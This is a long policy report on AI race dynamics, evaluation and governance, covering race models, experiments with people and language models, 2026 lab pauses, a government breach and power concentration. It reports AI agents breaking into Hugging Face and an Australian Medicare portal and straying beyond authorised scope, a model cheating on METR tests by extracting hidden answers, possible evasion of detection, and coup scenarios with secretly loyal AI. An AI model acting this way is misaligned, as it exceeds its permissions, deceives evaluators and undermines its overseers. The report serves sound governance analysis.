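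Partial publication could even make the race more dangerous if it helped rivals catch up but still let a lab pull ahead by cutting corners. In Armstrong's model, a leader has less room for safety work as its lead shrinks. To get the benefit Gan describes, a regulator has to remove the chance of getting ahead, which is a much stricter requirement than more openness.

Mandatory safety spending reduces risk, but labs respond by racing faster. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power, the labs spend 75% on capability research instead of 50%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also limited their speed. Better safety research has a similar effect. If each month of it produced 25% more knowledge, risk would fall to 63% at the old speed, but the labs speed up and it falls only to 66%. Across the improvements that Gan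 tested, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain. For the same reason, Gan expects the White House Accord of September 2026, which audits safety without limiting speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

One lab's restraint achieves little compared with a rule that binds all three. If one lab cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule and its rivals respond in their own interest, the rivals slow from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound everyone. Most of this drop comes from the reduction in the restrained lab's own hazard, since Gan's formula would still give about 61% if its rivals had not slowed. If the prize were smaller, rivals might respond to a little restraint by speeding up.

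### How much depends on the assumed inputs

Gan calls the whole calibration illustrative, so none of these percentages is a forecast. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed the 50% research share and then chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would arrive at it. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for labs to race this fast, but it cannot show that they do.

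The assumed danger affects which remedy looks best. Gan repeated the exercise with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, a figure that the forecasting group Samotsvety gave in 2022 for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. A common rule lowers this to about 4%, so the gap between racing and coordination shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. The two forces that separate racing from the common rule also change places:

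| Share of the gap that each change would close alone | At 75% | At 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Speed no longer helps a lab win the prize | 91% | 69% |
| Each lab counts all the hazard that its own research adds | 61% | 80% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because the forces multiply each other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the hazard gives the prize three times as much weight relative to the hazard. Someone who believes the higher figure would first try to share out the prize, perhaps with a windfall clause, while someone who believes the lower one would try to hold labs responsible for the danger they create, such as through liability or compulsory insurance, though no insurer could pay for a catastrophe on this scale.

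The calibration fails if Gan's figure for a takeoff at full speed is below about 12%, because discounting and ignored hazard would then push labs past the assumed 50% even without a contest. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%. Gan's figure should be higher, since those surveys ask about AI in general. Still, a reader who shares the typical researcher's view cannot use this model to attribute the race to the prize.

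The most important assumption is how much safety researchers learn during a delay. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. The AI Futures Project gave the 40% figure for a regime in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Applying it to a pause is Gan's own assumption. If safety researchers learned nothing in the extra time, delay would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems, and labs would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

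### The same race with people and with language models

Both models assume that developers calculate their best response to rivals. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited participants online and analysed 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. A Safe choice moved the company forward one step, and an Unsafe choice moved it one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company ahead at the end won a prize worth £2.

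Unsafe choices carried a private risk. Fernández Domingos and Han gave winners who had always chosen Unsafe a 10%, 60% or 90% chance, depending on their group, of losing all their earnings from the race. Winners who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced half that chance.

| Maximum risk | Participants | Average share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

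The researchers had predicted in advance that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. The standardised effect size was −0.03, where 0.2 is conventionally small. They also found no sign that people who took more risk in a separate gambling task chose Unsafe more often. They added the 10% group later, after seeing how the first participants behaved. The effect sizes for its differences from the other two groups were 0.34 and 0.32, which are small to moderate.

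The clearest other pattern in the data was imitation. When a rival had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a player who had last chosen Safe would switch to Unsafe were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high. For a player who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time, this raises the probability to about 65%.

The paper's title refers to a weaker result. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third, enough to move a 50% chance to 57%. The effect was barely significant in one of the two full analyses (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). It also disappeared among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that falling behind pushes people to take risks, though it may well do so.

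The experiment is even weaker evidence about the effect of competition itself, because every participant had a rival. The unsafe option also paid slightly more in each round whatever the rival did, so some people might have chosen it even without a rival. A setback hurt only the winner, whereas in both formal models a disaster hurts everyone. A version where some participants developed alone would come much closer to measuring how far competition reduces safety.

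*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) repeated the race in August with seven language models as players. Fernández Domingos and Han co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent replication. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, while the models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

The effect of falling behind also differed between the language models. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. When the prompt described its company's executive as a risk-taker, it chose Unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. Without that description, GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85% of the time in any position. Pham and colleagues warn that rank partly reflects earlier choices, since a player who has often chosen Unsafe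 is more likely to be in front.

It is unclear how well the players understood the game. When Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. Someone simulating labs with language models to test a governance measure could therefore get almost any answer by changing the model or the prompt.

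### What the labs did in 2026

The labs' conduct gives evidence both for and against the view that competition cuts safety work. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company requires as its models become more capable. It used to include a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, but version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped it. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

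This is close to what Armstrong's model would lead one to expect, with the amount of caution depending on the size of the lead. It is also better evidence than a general complaint about competitive pressure, because the company tied its own safety commitment to the position of its rivals. But a policy is a statement of what a company will do, and within months Anthropic and OpenAI had both slowed some of their work:

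- OpenAI paused training aimed at deployment for two weeks, as Axios (2026) reported on 18 August in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In July its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI (2026), in *Path to Astra*, it also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.
- Anthropic (2026), in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, announced on 31 August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. A month earlier it had disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests.
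- OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September and said that it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.
- OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, described tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

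The pauses are evidence against the simplest version of the race argument, in which a lab with a close rival never stops for safety, but they do not refute Gan's model. Each pause followed bad behaviour by the company's own systems, which gives a lab reason to think the hazard is higher than it had assumed. That raises the benefit of waiting, perhaps enough for even a racing lab to pause. Incidents also harm the lab in ways that neither model includes, such as through lost customers and official investigations, and the lab can reduce this harm by stopping work.

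The pauses do not confirm the model either. In Gan's model, each lab chooses one research share and keeps it for the whole takeoff period, so the model does not cover a two-week pause. A lab that cared about safety regardless of competition would also pause after an incident. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing whether labs with a comfortable lead pause for longer, or whether any lab pauses for long without an incident. Companies are also more likely to announce a pause than a shortcut, so the public record probably makes them look more careful than they are.

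Calls for joint restraint fit the model somewhat better. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for industry coordination on the pace of development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). In Gan's model, every lab would gain from a common rule, but each would speed up again if the rule were only a pledge. A company in that position would sincerely ask for the rule while continuing to race. A company that only wanted to look responsible would also ask for the rule and keep racing, so we can't tell from the essay which explanation is right.

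### Which figures a designer can use

Very few of these numbers belong in a draft regulation.

| Finding | Evidence | How a designer can use it |
|---|---|---|
| A leader can afford safety of D/e | Formal model | Direction only: narrow leads and costly defeats make caution harder |
| 18 months and 75% when racing, 69 months and 6% under a common rule | Formal model with assumed inputs | Direction only |
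| One lab's restraint achieves 27% of the common rule's gain | The same model, at 75% danger | As a warning against relying on one lab, but not as a forecast |
| Faster racing gives back 26% to 34% of a gain in safety research | The same model | As a reason to expect some loss, of unknown size |
| An Unsafe choice by a rival raises the odds of another by 80% to 90% | Exploratory analysis of an experiment | Direction only, for people in a simple game |
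| Labs have paused some work for two weeks to several weeks after incidents | Observed conduct | As a rough guide to how long voluntary pauses have lasted |

A designer can take only the last row more or less at face value. If a safety test takes six months, a rule that relies on labs to wait voluntarily requires much longer pauses than those of August 2026.

A regulator choosing between a pledge from one lab and a limit on all of them needs to know which would help more, but not whether the pledge would achieve 27% or 40% of the benefit. However, the case for delaying every lab by a year depends on what safety researchers would learn in that year, which nobody has measured. Before proposing such a delay, a policy designer should ask the labs which safety questions they could answer with 12 more months.

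## Finding where bad information blocks coordination

A shared rule on the pace of AI development needs a legislature willing to pass it, a regulator that understands what it is regulating, and someone who can tell when a lab breaks it. Each requirement depends on different people having different information.

| Who | What they need to know | What fails if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Rival labs | How fast the others are developing models they have not released | Each lab suspects the others of speeding up, and speeds up too |
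| Regulators | What a model can do, and what has already gone wrong | Limits apply to the wrong models, and nobody responds to accidents |
| Voters and legislators | Whether the danger is real and who is responsible for it | No majority forms for a rule, or the next government repeals it |

The remedies differ as well. A country can have excellent newspapers and a regulator who has no idea what is running inside the labs.

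### When rivals can slow down together

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but doubted that such an agreement could be enforceable. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, start from this exchange and ask why coordination is hard. Their second paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), asks when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them. The model in the second paper works as follows:

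1. Each firm chooses a development speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. Its capability is the total of its past speed.
2. A safety threshold rises at a steady speed, g, which is less than 1. It represents progress in safety research or in society's preparedness.
3. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the leader passes it, a disaster can strike at any time, and the risk is at least as high the further ahead the leader gets.
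4. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good.
5. Until then, a firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at the smaller rate β.

Firms that race move at full speed. Firms that pace move along the threshold at speed g. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing from the threshold as a single rate, the effective hazard, and find three outcomes:

- **Only racing**, if the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β). This is the extra profit growth that the firms get from racing together instead of pacing together. If the danger is smaller than that, they would rather race even if they trusted each other completely.
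- **Either racing or pacing**, if the hazard is between the two limits. Both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone.
- **Only pacing**, if the hazard is above (1 − g)α. This is the profit growth a firm gives up when it slows down by itself. If the danger is greater, a spell of slower development pays even against a rival that never slows.

Suppose a year at full speed raises a firm's profit by about 20% and lowers its rival's by about 10%, and safety advances at half of full speed. The limits on the hazard are then 5% and 10% a year. At a hazard of 3%, the firms race. At 7%, they could race or not, depending on what each expects the other to do.

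### What a lag in seeing internal models does

Labs use their newest models internally before they release them, so rivals see each advance late. Fudenberg and Koh add this lag to the model. A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing pulls ahead until its rival notices. The rival can then race too, but it cannot go faster than full speed, so it never closes the gap. A longer lag makes this permanent lead larger and cheating more tempting.

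The lag affects the outcome only when the hazard is in a middle range, where firms can sustain pacing if the lag is short enough. At lower hazards they race however much they can see, and at higher hazards they can sustain pacing however little they can see. The table applies the paper's formula to the example above, with a constant hazard beyond the threshold and profits discounted at 15% a year.

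| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | None |
| 5.2% | About 5 months |
| 6% | About 2 years |
| 8% | About 8 years |
| 10% or more | Any |

A lag of a few months would therefore matter only near the bottom of the range. But these inputs are invented, and the AI industry may move much faster. If every rate were ten times as high, the two years would shrink to about eleven weeks, and labs could easily keep a model to themselves for that long.

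Fudenberg and Koh suggest that labs could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator track their internal development. This assumes everyone agrees where the safety threshold is. Two labs that could see each other's models perfectly might still disagree about whether those models were dangerous, and each could sincerely believe the other had broken the agreement. Better monitoring would also come too late for firms that are already far above the threshold. In the model, these firms go on racing because they would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

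*Racing to Ruin* gives another reason for caution. In its model, a firm that stops can never restart, its rival learns of the stop only after a delay, and each firm suspects that the other may be of a type that never stops. Both firms race until disaster if trust is low, and two rational firms very probably stop if it is high. At intermediate levels of trust, Fudenberg and Koh find that faster detection can make things worse before it makes them better. A firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped has less reason to stop first, because it loses little by waiting for confirmation. Stopping first becomes worthwhile again only when detection is very fast, because the rival then follows almost at once. A monitoring system that speeds up detection, but not enough, could therefore be worse than none, though only at these intermediate levels of trust.

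### Why knowing a rival's position can be dangerous

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the harm done by knowledge depends on the kind of knowledge and how bitter the rivalry is. The table shows the chance of disaster with two teams, based on the model's formulas.

| Conditions | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing is as bad as a disaster | 50% | 67% | 67% |
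| Losing is half as bad as a disaster | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Losing is as bad as a disaster, but capability varies twice as much | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Ignorance is always safest here, but regulators can't stop labs from knowing how good their own models are. The practical choice is whether labs should also know their rivals' capabilities, and neither option is always safer. Armstrong and colleagues explain that a team that knows only its own capability takes risks when that capability is low, while a team that knows everyone's takes risks when the race is close.

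Their result also relies on the assumption that even the smallest lead guarantees a win. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) relaxes this assumption, so that a small lead only improves a team's odds. Teams that learn they are far apart compete less, while teams that learn they are close cut corners. When small leads decide the race, the corner-cutting outweighs the reduced competition, and public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge. As luck becomes more important, the reduced competition outweighs the corner-cutting, and public knowledge makes the race safer.

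The contrast with Fudenberg and Koh comes mostly from timing. Teams in Armstrong's model choose their level of safety once, so they can use information about a rival only to decide how much risk to take. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms watch each other over time and can respond. A firm that slows down can hope that its rival will notice and slow down too, and a firm that speeds up has to expect its rival to speed up too.

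The two models are compatible, though neither has been tested on real labs. Together they suggest that labs need to know whether their rivals are keeping to the agreed pace, but not precisely how they rank. An inspector could confirm each month that every lab is within the limit without publishing anyone's test scores. This would give labs the reassurance that Fudenberg and Koh's firms need, and less of the information that tempts Armstrong's teams to cut corners.

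### What a regulator learns from a test

An inspector who checks a limit needs something to measure, and a common measure is a model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task the model completes half the time, with length defined as how long a skilled person would need. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different answers (METR, 2026).

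The model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer, and in others it used its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. The result depended on how it scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
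|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

Suppose a law required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under the first method and covered under the other two. It isn't obvious which result is right. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task, but finding and exploiting a flaw in a test is itself a capability regulators should worry about.

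METR considered none of the figures robust. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, partly because of other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be correct, but OpenAI was the company under evaluation. OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to approve METR's post. METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, since OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that used confidential information.

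METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported so much misbehaviour, because this suggested that the company would also catch something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. Even with better scoring, then, a regulator who receives a clean report cannot tell whether the model is safe or the monitoring has failed. According to METR, checking this would take deep access to a company's internal systems, which evaluators don't get in an ordinary pre-release test.

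### How long Australia waited to hear about a breach

When an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June 2026, the government took three months to find out. Regulators should be able to learn about an incident more easily than they can learn from testing what a model might do, because the incident has already happened and the company only has to report it.

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent got into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI said in its notification that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information. Almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages, released in November, show how the time was spent. The dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

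| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had not documented the breach | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI knew but had not told Australia | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| The agency had the email, but the Prime Minister's office and national cybersecurity officials did not know | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

OpenAI sent its email to an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff found it almost 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox.

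Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him as saying the company had learned "that it is better to inform, even with partial information." He also said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

Secrecy does not account for all 92 days. OpenAI itself may not have known about the breach for more than half of that time. It found the breach when it reviewed billions of past training and evaluation runs after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Without that attack, it might have taken even longer to find. The government was responsible for the last nine days of the delay.

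### How AI could mislead the public

Voters and legislators depend on the other two groups for much of what they know. No Australian voter could have demanded a response to the breach in August, because only OpenAI knew about it. The public also has its own information problems, because AI can persuade people of false claims and give them reasons to doubt true ones.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on persuasion, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model for around 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

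Ordinary people shifted opinion by 4.7 points relative to the control group. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted it by 8.3 points after choosing the topics and doing about eight hours of paid research. The AI models shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and an AI model raised it by about 21 pence.

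The models seem to have won by writing more. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to human length and speed, the average number of checkable claims per conversation fell from 37 to 12, and the models lost their advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching.

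Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants were hardly any more likely to suspect a persuader of making things up when more of its claims were false. A further worry for AI governance is that the companies that build these models can decide which positions the models will argue for, including on whether to regulate those companies.

The opposite danger is the liar's dividend, a term that the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron introduced. Once people know that AI can fake evidence, a politician can dismiss true evidence as fake. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) tested this in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. When the evidence of a scandal was a written report, politicians who falsely blamed misinformation kept more support than those who apologised or said nothing. The tactic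 was largely ineffective against video.

The experiments predate the best current video generators, so video may no longer offer the same protection. Evidence about AI accidents is mostly text, such as logs, emails and test results, so a company or minister that denied an accident would be disputing the kind of evidence that denial worked against in the experiments.

In *Tackling Threats to Informed Decision-Making in Democratic Societies*, Seger, Avin and colleagues (2020) treat these problems as threats to a society's "epistemic security", its ability to produce, share and assess reliable information when it has to act together. They point out that a society can fail at this even when good information is available, because people lack the attention to find it or don't trust those who provide it. Their argument relies largely on scenarios, so it describes a way coordination could fail but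 doesn't show how often it does.

### Why sceptics expect small effects

Many researchers think that fears about misinformation are exaggerated. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation Reloaded?* that easily produced AI content will change little, because false content was already plentiful and low demand limits its influence. *Misunderstanding the Harms of Online Misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) reviews evidence that most people see little false content online, and that exposure is concentrated in a small group already inclined to look for it.

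The persuasion experiments support the sceptics more than their headline results suggest. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect an effect from human persuaders, and they found no detectable effect on a new decision to donate. Because the effects fade so much within months, a single conversation is unlikely to defeat a law that takes two years to pass. The researchers also acknowledge that few people outside a paid study would spend 14 minutes arguing about policy with a chatbot.

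But the sceptics' evidence mostly concerns posts and articles people come across online, and much of it predates the widespread use of chatbots. Hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots every week, and some of them discuss politics. Someone who does so regularly might be persuaded again before the effect of the last conversation fades. Nobody has yet measured this over a whole election campaign.

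The Medicare breach is also weak evidence against epistemic collapse. A dispute over established facts would have been an early sign of collapse. Instead, the company apologised, the government set up a task force, and Parliament questioned an executive in public, so the institutions worked once people had the information. This is only one case, though, and because the company had reported the breach itself, it was an easier test than a case in which the company denied everything.

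### Which link to act on first

The evidence that bad information blocks coordination is strongest between developers and regulators, where it comes from observed conduct. A leading evaluator could not settle on a figure for one model's capability, and a government did not learn of a breach for three months. The evidence for rivals comes from formal models that nobody has tested against the behaviour of labs. For the public, there is strong experimental evidence that AI persuades people, but almost none that this has stopped a country from agreeing on a rule. A governance designer with a limited budget should therefore start by improving the information regulators have.

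**Reporting duties** are the obvious first measure, but a deadline alone would leave most of the delay in place. If Australia had required OpenAI to report within three days of documenting the breach, the 92 days would have fallen to about 66. To shorten the longest stage, a law would also have to require developers to search their logs for incidents regularly. The government also needs a staffed contact point that must pass on serious reports the same day.

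Rules that depend on test results should specify in advance how to score cheating. It would be safer to require results under every scoring method and apply the strictest safeguards any result triggers, unless the developer can show that the higher figure is wrong. This will sometimes impose stricter safeguards than a model's capabilities warrant. Evaluators also need a legal right to publish their conclusions without the developer's approval, with an exception for trade secrets.

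The regulator's inspectors could also confirm to rival labs that a lab is keeping to the agreed pace. This would take little extra work if they already have access to the lab's internal models. Inspections should be frequent from the start, because slow monitoring may encourage labs to wait for one another. If the labs see the hazard as low, verification cannot replace a binding limit, because they would race even with perfect information.

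**Provenance** systems attach a digital signature to a file so that anyone can check who issued it and whether it has changed. A regulator could sign its incident reports and the logs it collects to make them harder to dismiss as fakes. This is a fairly cheap defence against the liar's dividend, and it doesn't require the government to decide which claims are true. It would do little about persuasion, because a signature shows where a claim came from, not whether it is accurate. Labels may not help much either, because Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which telling people that AI had written a message did not make it less persuasive. Their experiment suggests that limiting the length and speed of chatbots' replies in political conversations could work better, but this would be hard to enforce and would also make honest answers shorter.

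**Protected channels for staff** help when a company has not disclosed something it knows. An OpenAI employee could have told the Australian government about the breach at any time in the 29 days before the company did, and an employee of a lab that was secretly speeding up could tell an inspector. These channels only work if the law protects employees from dismissal and overrides any confidentiality agreement. Some employees would probably be willing to use them, since more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a public statement in July 2026 in favour of developing the tools to pace AI. But OpenAI's employees could not have reported the breach in June or July if nobody at the company had noticed it yet.

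## Tracing how job loss and concentrated power feed each other

Even a government that hears about every AI accident the same day needs a reason to act on its citizens' behalf, and several writers argue that AI could weaken that reason. Governments and companies treat people well partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation, and they may need these much less once machines can do most jobs. Job loss would then concentrate power, and those who gained it could use it to automate more jobs.

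### How people could lose influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, sets out the argument in its most general form. Nobody in it plots to take over, and no AI system rebels. It runs as follows:

1. The economy, the state and culture mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People influence them openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and also simply by supplying the work and thought that keep them running.
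3. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in most roles. Firms and governments that refuse to use it lose ground to those that do.
4. Institutions that no longer depend on people have less reason to serve them.
5. Influence lost in one area makes the others harder to defend.
6. In the end, people may be unable to command resources or change decisions, and perhaps even to feed themselves.

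The argument depends mostly on the influence people have through their work. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. A constitution can't protect it the way it protects the right to vote, because it depends on employers needing workers.

Their main example of how the areas reinforce one another starts with a society that tries to protect human workers through laws and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing workers have a reason to change both, and a growing amount of money to spend on it. If they succeed, weaker rules let them automate further and grow richer. In another example, a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to keep representing its citizens. AI also gives that state more influence over what citizens believe, which makes it harder for them to organise.

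Both examples are scenarios, and Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate how strong the links are, so the effects of a wave of layoffs could die away or keep growing. Researchers could test part of the first example by comparing equally rich companies. If those that had replaced many workers won no more political concessions than the others, job loss would add nothing to the influence that companies get from their wealth.

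### Why a government might stop investing in people

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) makes a narrower argument about incentives. Its title refers to the resource curse, the tendency of countries with a lot of oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. A government that gets its money from oil doesn't need productive taxpayers, and Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that get their money from AI to be in the same position.

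They think a company that adopts AI would begin by hiring fewer junior staff, which would let it shrink without firing anyone. Layoffs would follow, often when a recession or a bad quarter provides an excuse, and then move up through management. They call this process pyramid replacement. They expect large office-based firms to do this first, and acknowledge that regulation, unions or sceptical managers could slow it down.

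A hypothetical example shows what this could do to public spending. Suppose a school programme costs the state $10,000 per pupil and raises each pupil's lifetime earnings by $50,000. If the state takes 30% of that gain in tax, it gets back $15,000, a profit of $5,000. If AI reduces the gain in earnings to $20,000, the state gets back only $6,000. The programme stops paying for itself once the gain falls below about $33,000, even though it would still raise pupils' earnings considerably.

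Drago and Laine use this kind of reasoning against the common reply that some jobs will survive because people prefer a human. Parents may well want a human teacher, but that gives the state no reason to pay for one. They give a similar answer to the question of who would buy an automated economy's products. States want territory and security, owners may want to colonise Mars, and all need land, energy and computing power. States and owners could trade with one another while businesses that serve ordinary customers close.

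The argument leaves out much of what governments do. They spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom will never work again, because pensioners vote and because most people think they deserve support. As long as elections decide who governs, a vote can protect someone who is no longer economically useful. The fall in wages is also uncertain. Drago and Laine cite modelling by Korinek and Suh in which wages collapse as AI takes over tasks, but in another scenario from the same work, wages fall sharply and then recover because AI stops taking over new tasks.

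### Seizing power while most people still have jobs

Power could also become concentrated without mass unemployment. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examine how a small group could use AI to take over a state. People who plan a coup have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of them refuse. An AI system that did the soldiers' and officials' work would remove that obstacle, even if most people still had jobs.

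Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, a research institute, described two versions in an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives careers advice:

- The head of an AI company has its models trained to be secretly loyal to them. Each generation passes the loyalty on to the next, and the company sells the models to governments and armies. Later, the head of the company uses them to take control.
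- A head of state has government and military systems trained to obey them personally instead of the law. If they later cancel an election, those systems help them do it.

Neither version requires a fully automated army. Hadshar points out that small groups of soldiers have sometimes taken over a country by controlling its information and convincing the rest of the army that they had already won. Good public information would therefore make a coup harder as well as help regulators.

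Zershaaneh Qureshi, who conducted the interview, objected that armies buy new technology very slowly. Hadshar replied that they can move fast when they fear a rival, as with the Manhattan Project, and that an army with no habit of vetting AI would then be in trouble. She also worries about a company so far ahead that only its own systems are powerful enough to check its products. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a front-runner with a wide lead can be more careful, but the same lead would make a coup easier.

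The three accounts call for different evidence and different safeguards.

| | *Gradual Disempowerment* | *The Intelligence Curse* | *AI-Enabled Coups* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains control | Possibly no human at all | A few states, companies and owners | One leader or a small group |
| Does it need mass job loss? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does anyone have to intend it? | No | No, people only have to follow their incentives | Yes |
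| A possible early sign | People can no longer overrule automated decisions | AI taxes provide a growing share of state revenue | Government systems obey a person instead of an office |

Sharing out the profits from AI would directly address the incentives that worry Drago and Laine, but it would do very little to stop a coup. To prevent one, a government would need to inspect how military and administrative systems had been trained.

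### How wealth and control of information add to power

Hadshar expects the worst outcomes to combine attempts to seize power with extreme wealth and control of information. Wealth matters partly because AI would make it more useful. A billionaire today has trouble turning money into work because people have only certain skills and may refuse, organisations become unwieldy as they grow, and a new worker takes about twenty years to raise. But someone with enough computing power could run another copy of an AI worker almost immediately. The same fortune would then buy more power than it does now.

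Money would also buy a better understanding of events. A rich company could run millions of copies of its best private model on a question while everyone else used an older public one. Hadshar thinks journalists and courts may be more important checks on power than the general public, so it matters which AI tools they use and who controls those tools. She also worries about persuasion, which Hackenburg and colleagues have measured.

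She doesn't expect a country like the United States to abolish voting. In the scenario she describes, small groups within the parties choose the candidates with the help of biased AI systems from large technology companies. The candidates compete to offer the best handouts, and voters are content because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment.

The information part of this scenario is the least developed. In *New 80k problem profile*, a forum post about her article, Hadshar reports finding "surprisingly little analysis" of how people could lose the ability to understand what is happening and act in their own interests. Any claim that AI is concentrating power also needs a baseline. Hadshar notes in *Extreme power concentration* that the three richest men already have a combined fortune of more than $1 trillion, and that nearly six billion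 people have no free and fair elections where they live. She adds that global income inequality is falling. To detect an effect of AI, a designer has to look for a change from these figures, since high concentration alone doesn't show that AI caused it.

### What oil states can show about AI

No government has ever depended on AI revenue, so writers use governments that depend on oil revenue as a comparison. Researchers disagree about whether oil damages democracy more than the phrase "resource curse" suggests.

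Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found a strong association between oil exports and authoritarian rule, in the Middle East and elsewhere. Ross tested three explanations. Oil money may let a government keep taxes low and spend generously, so that people demand less of their government. The money may pay for repression. Or it may bring growth without moving people into the industrial and service jobs that tend to make them push for democracy.

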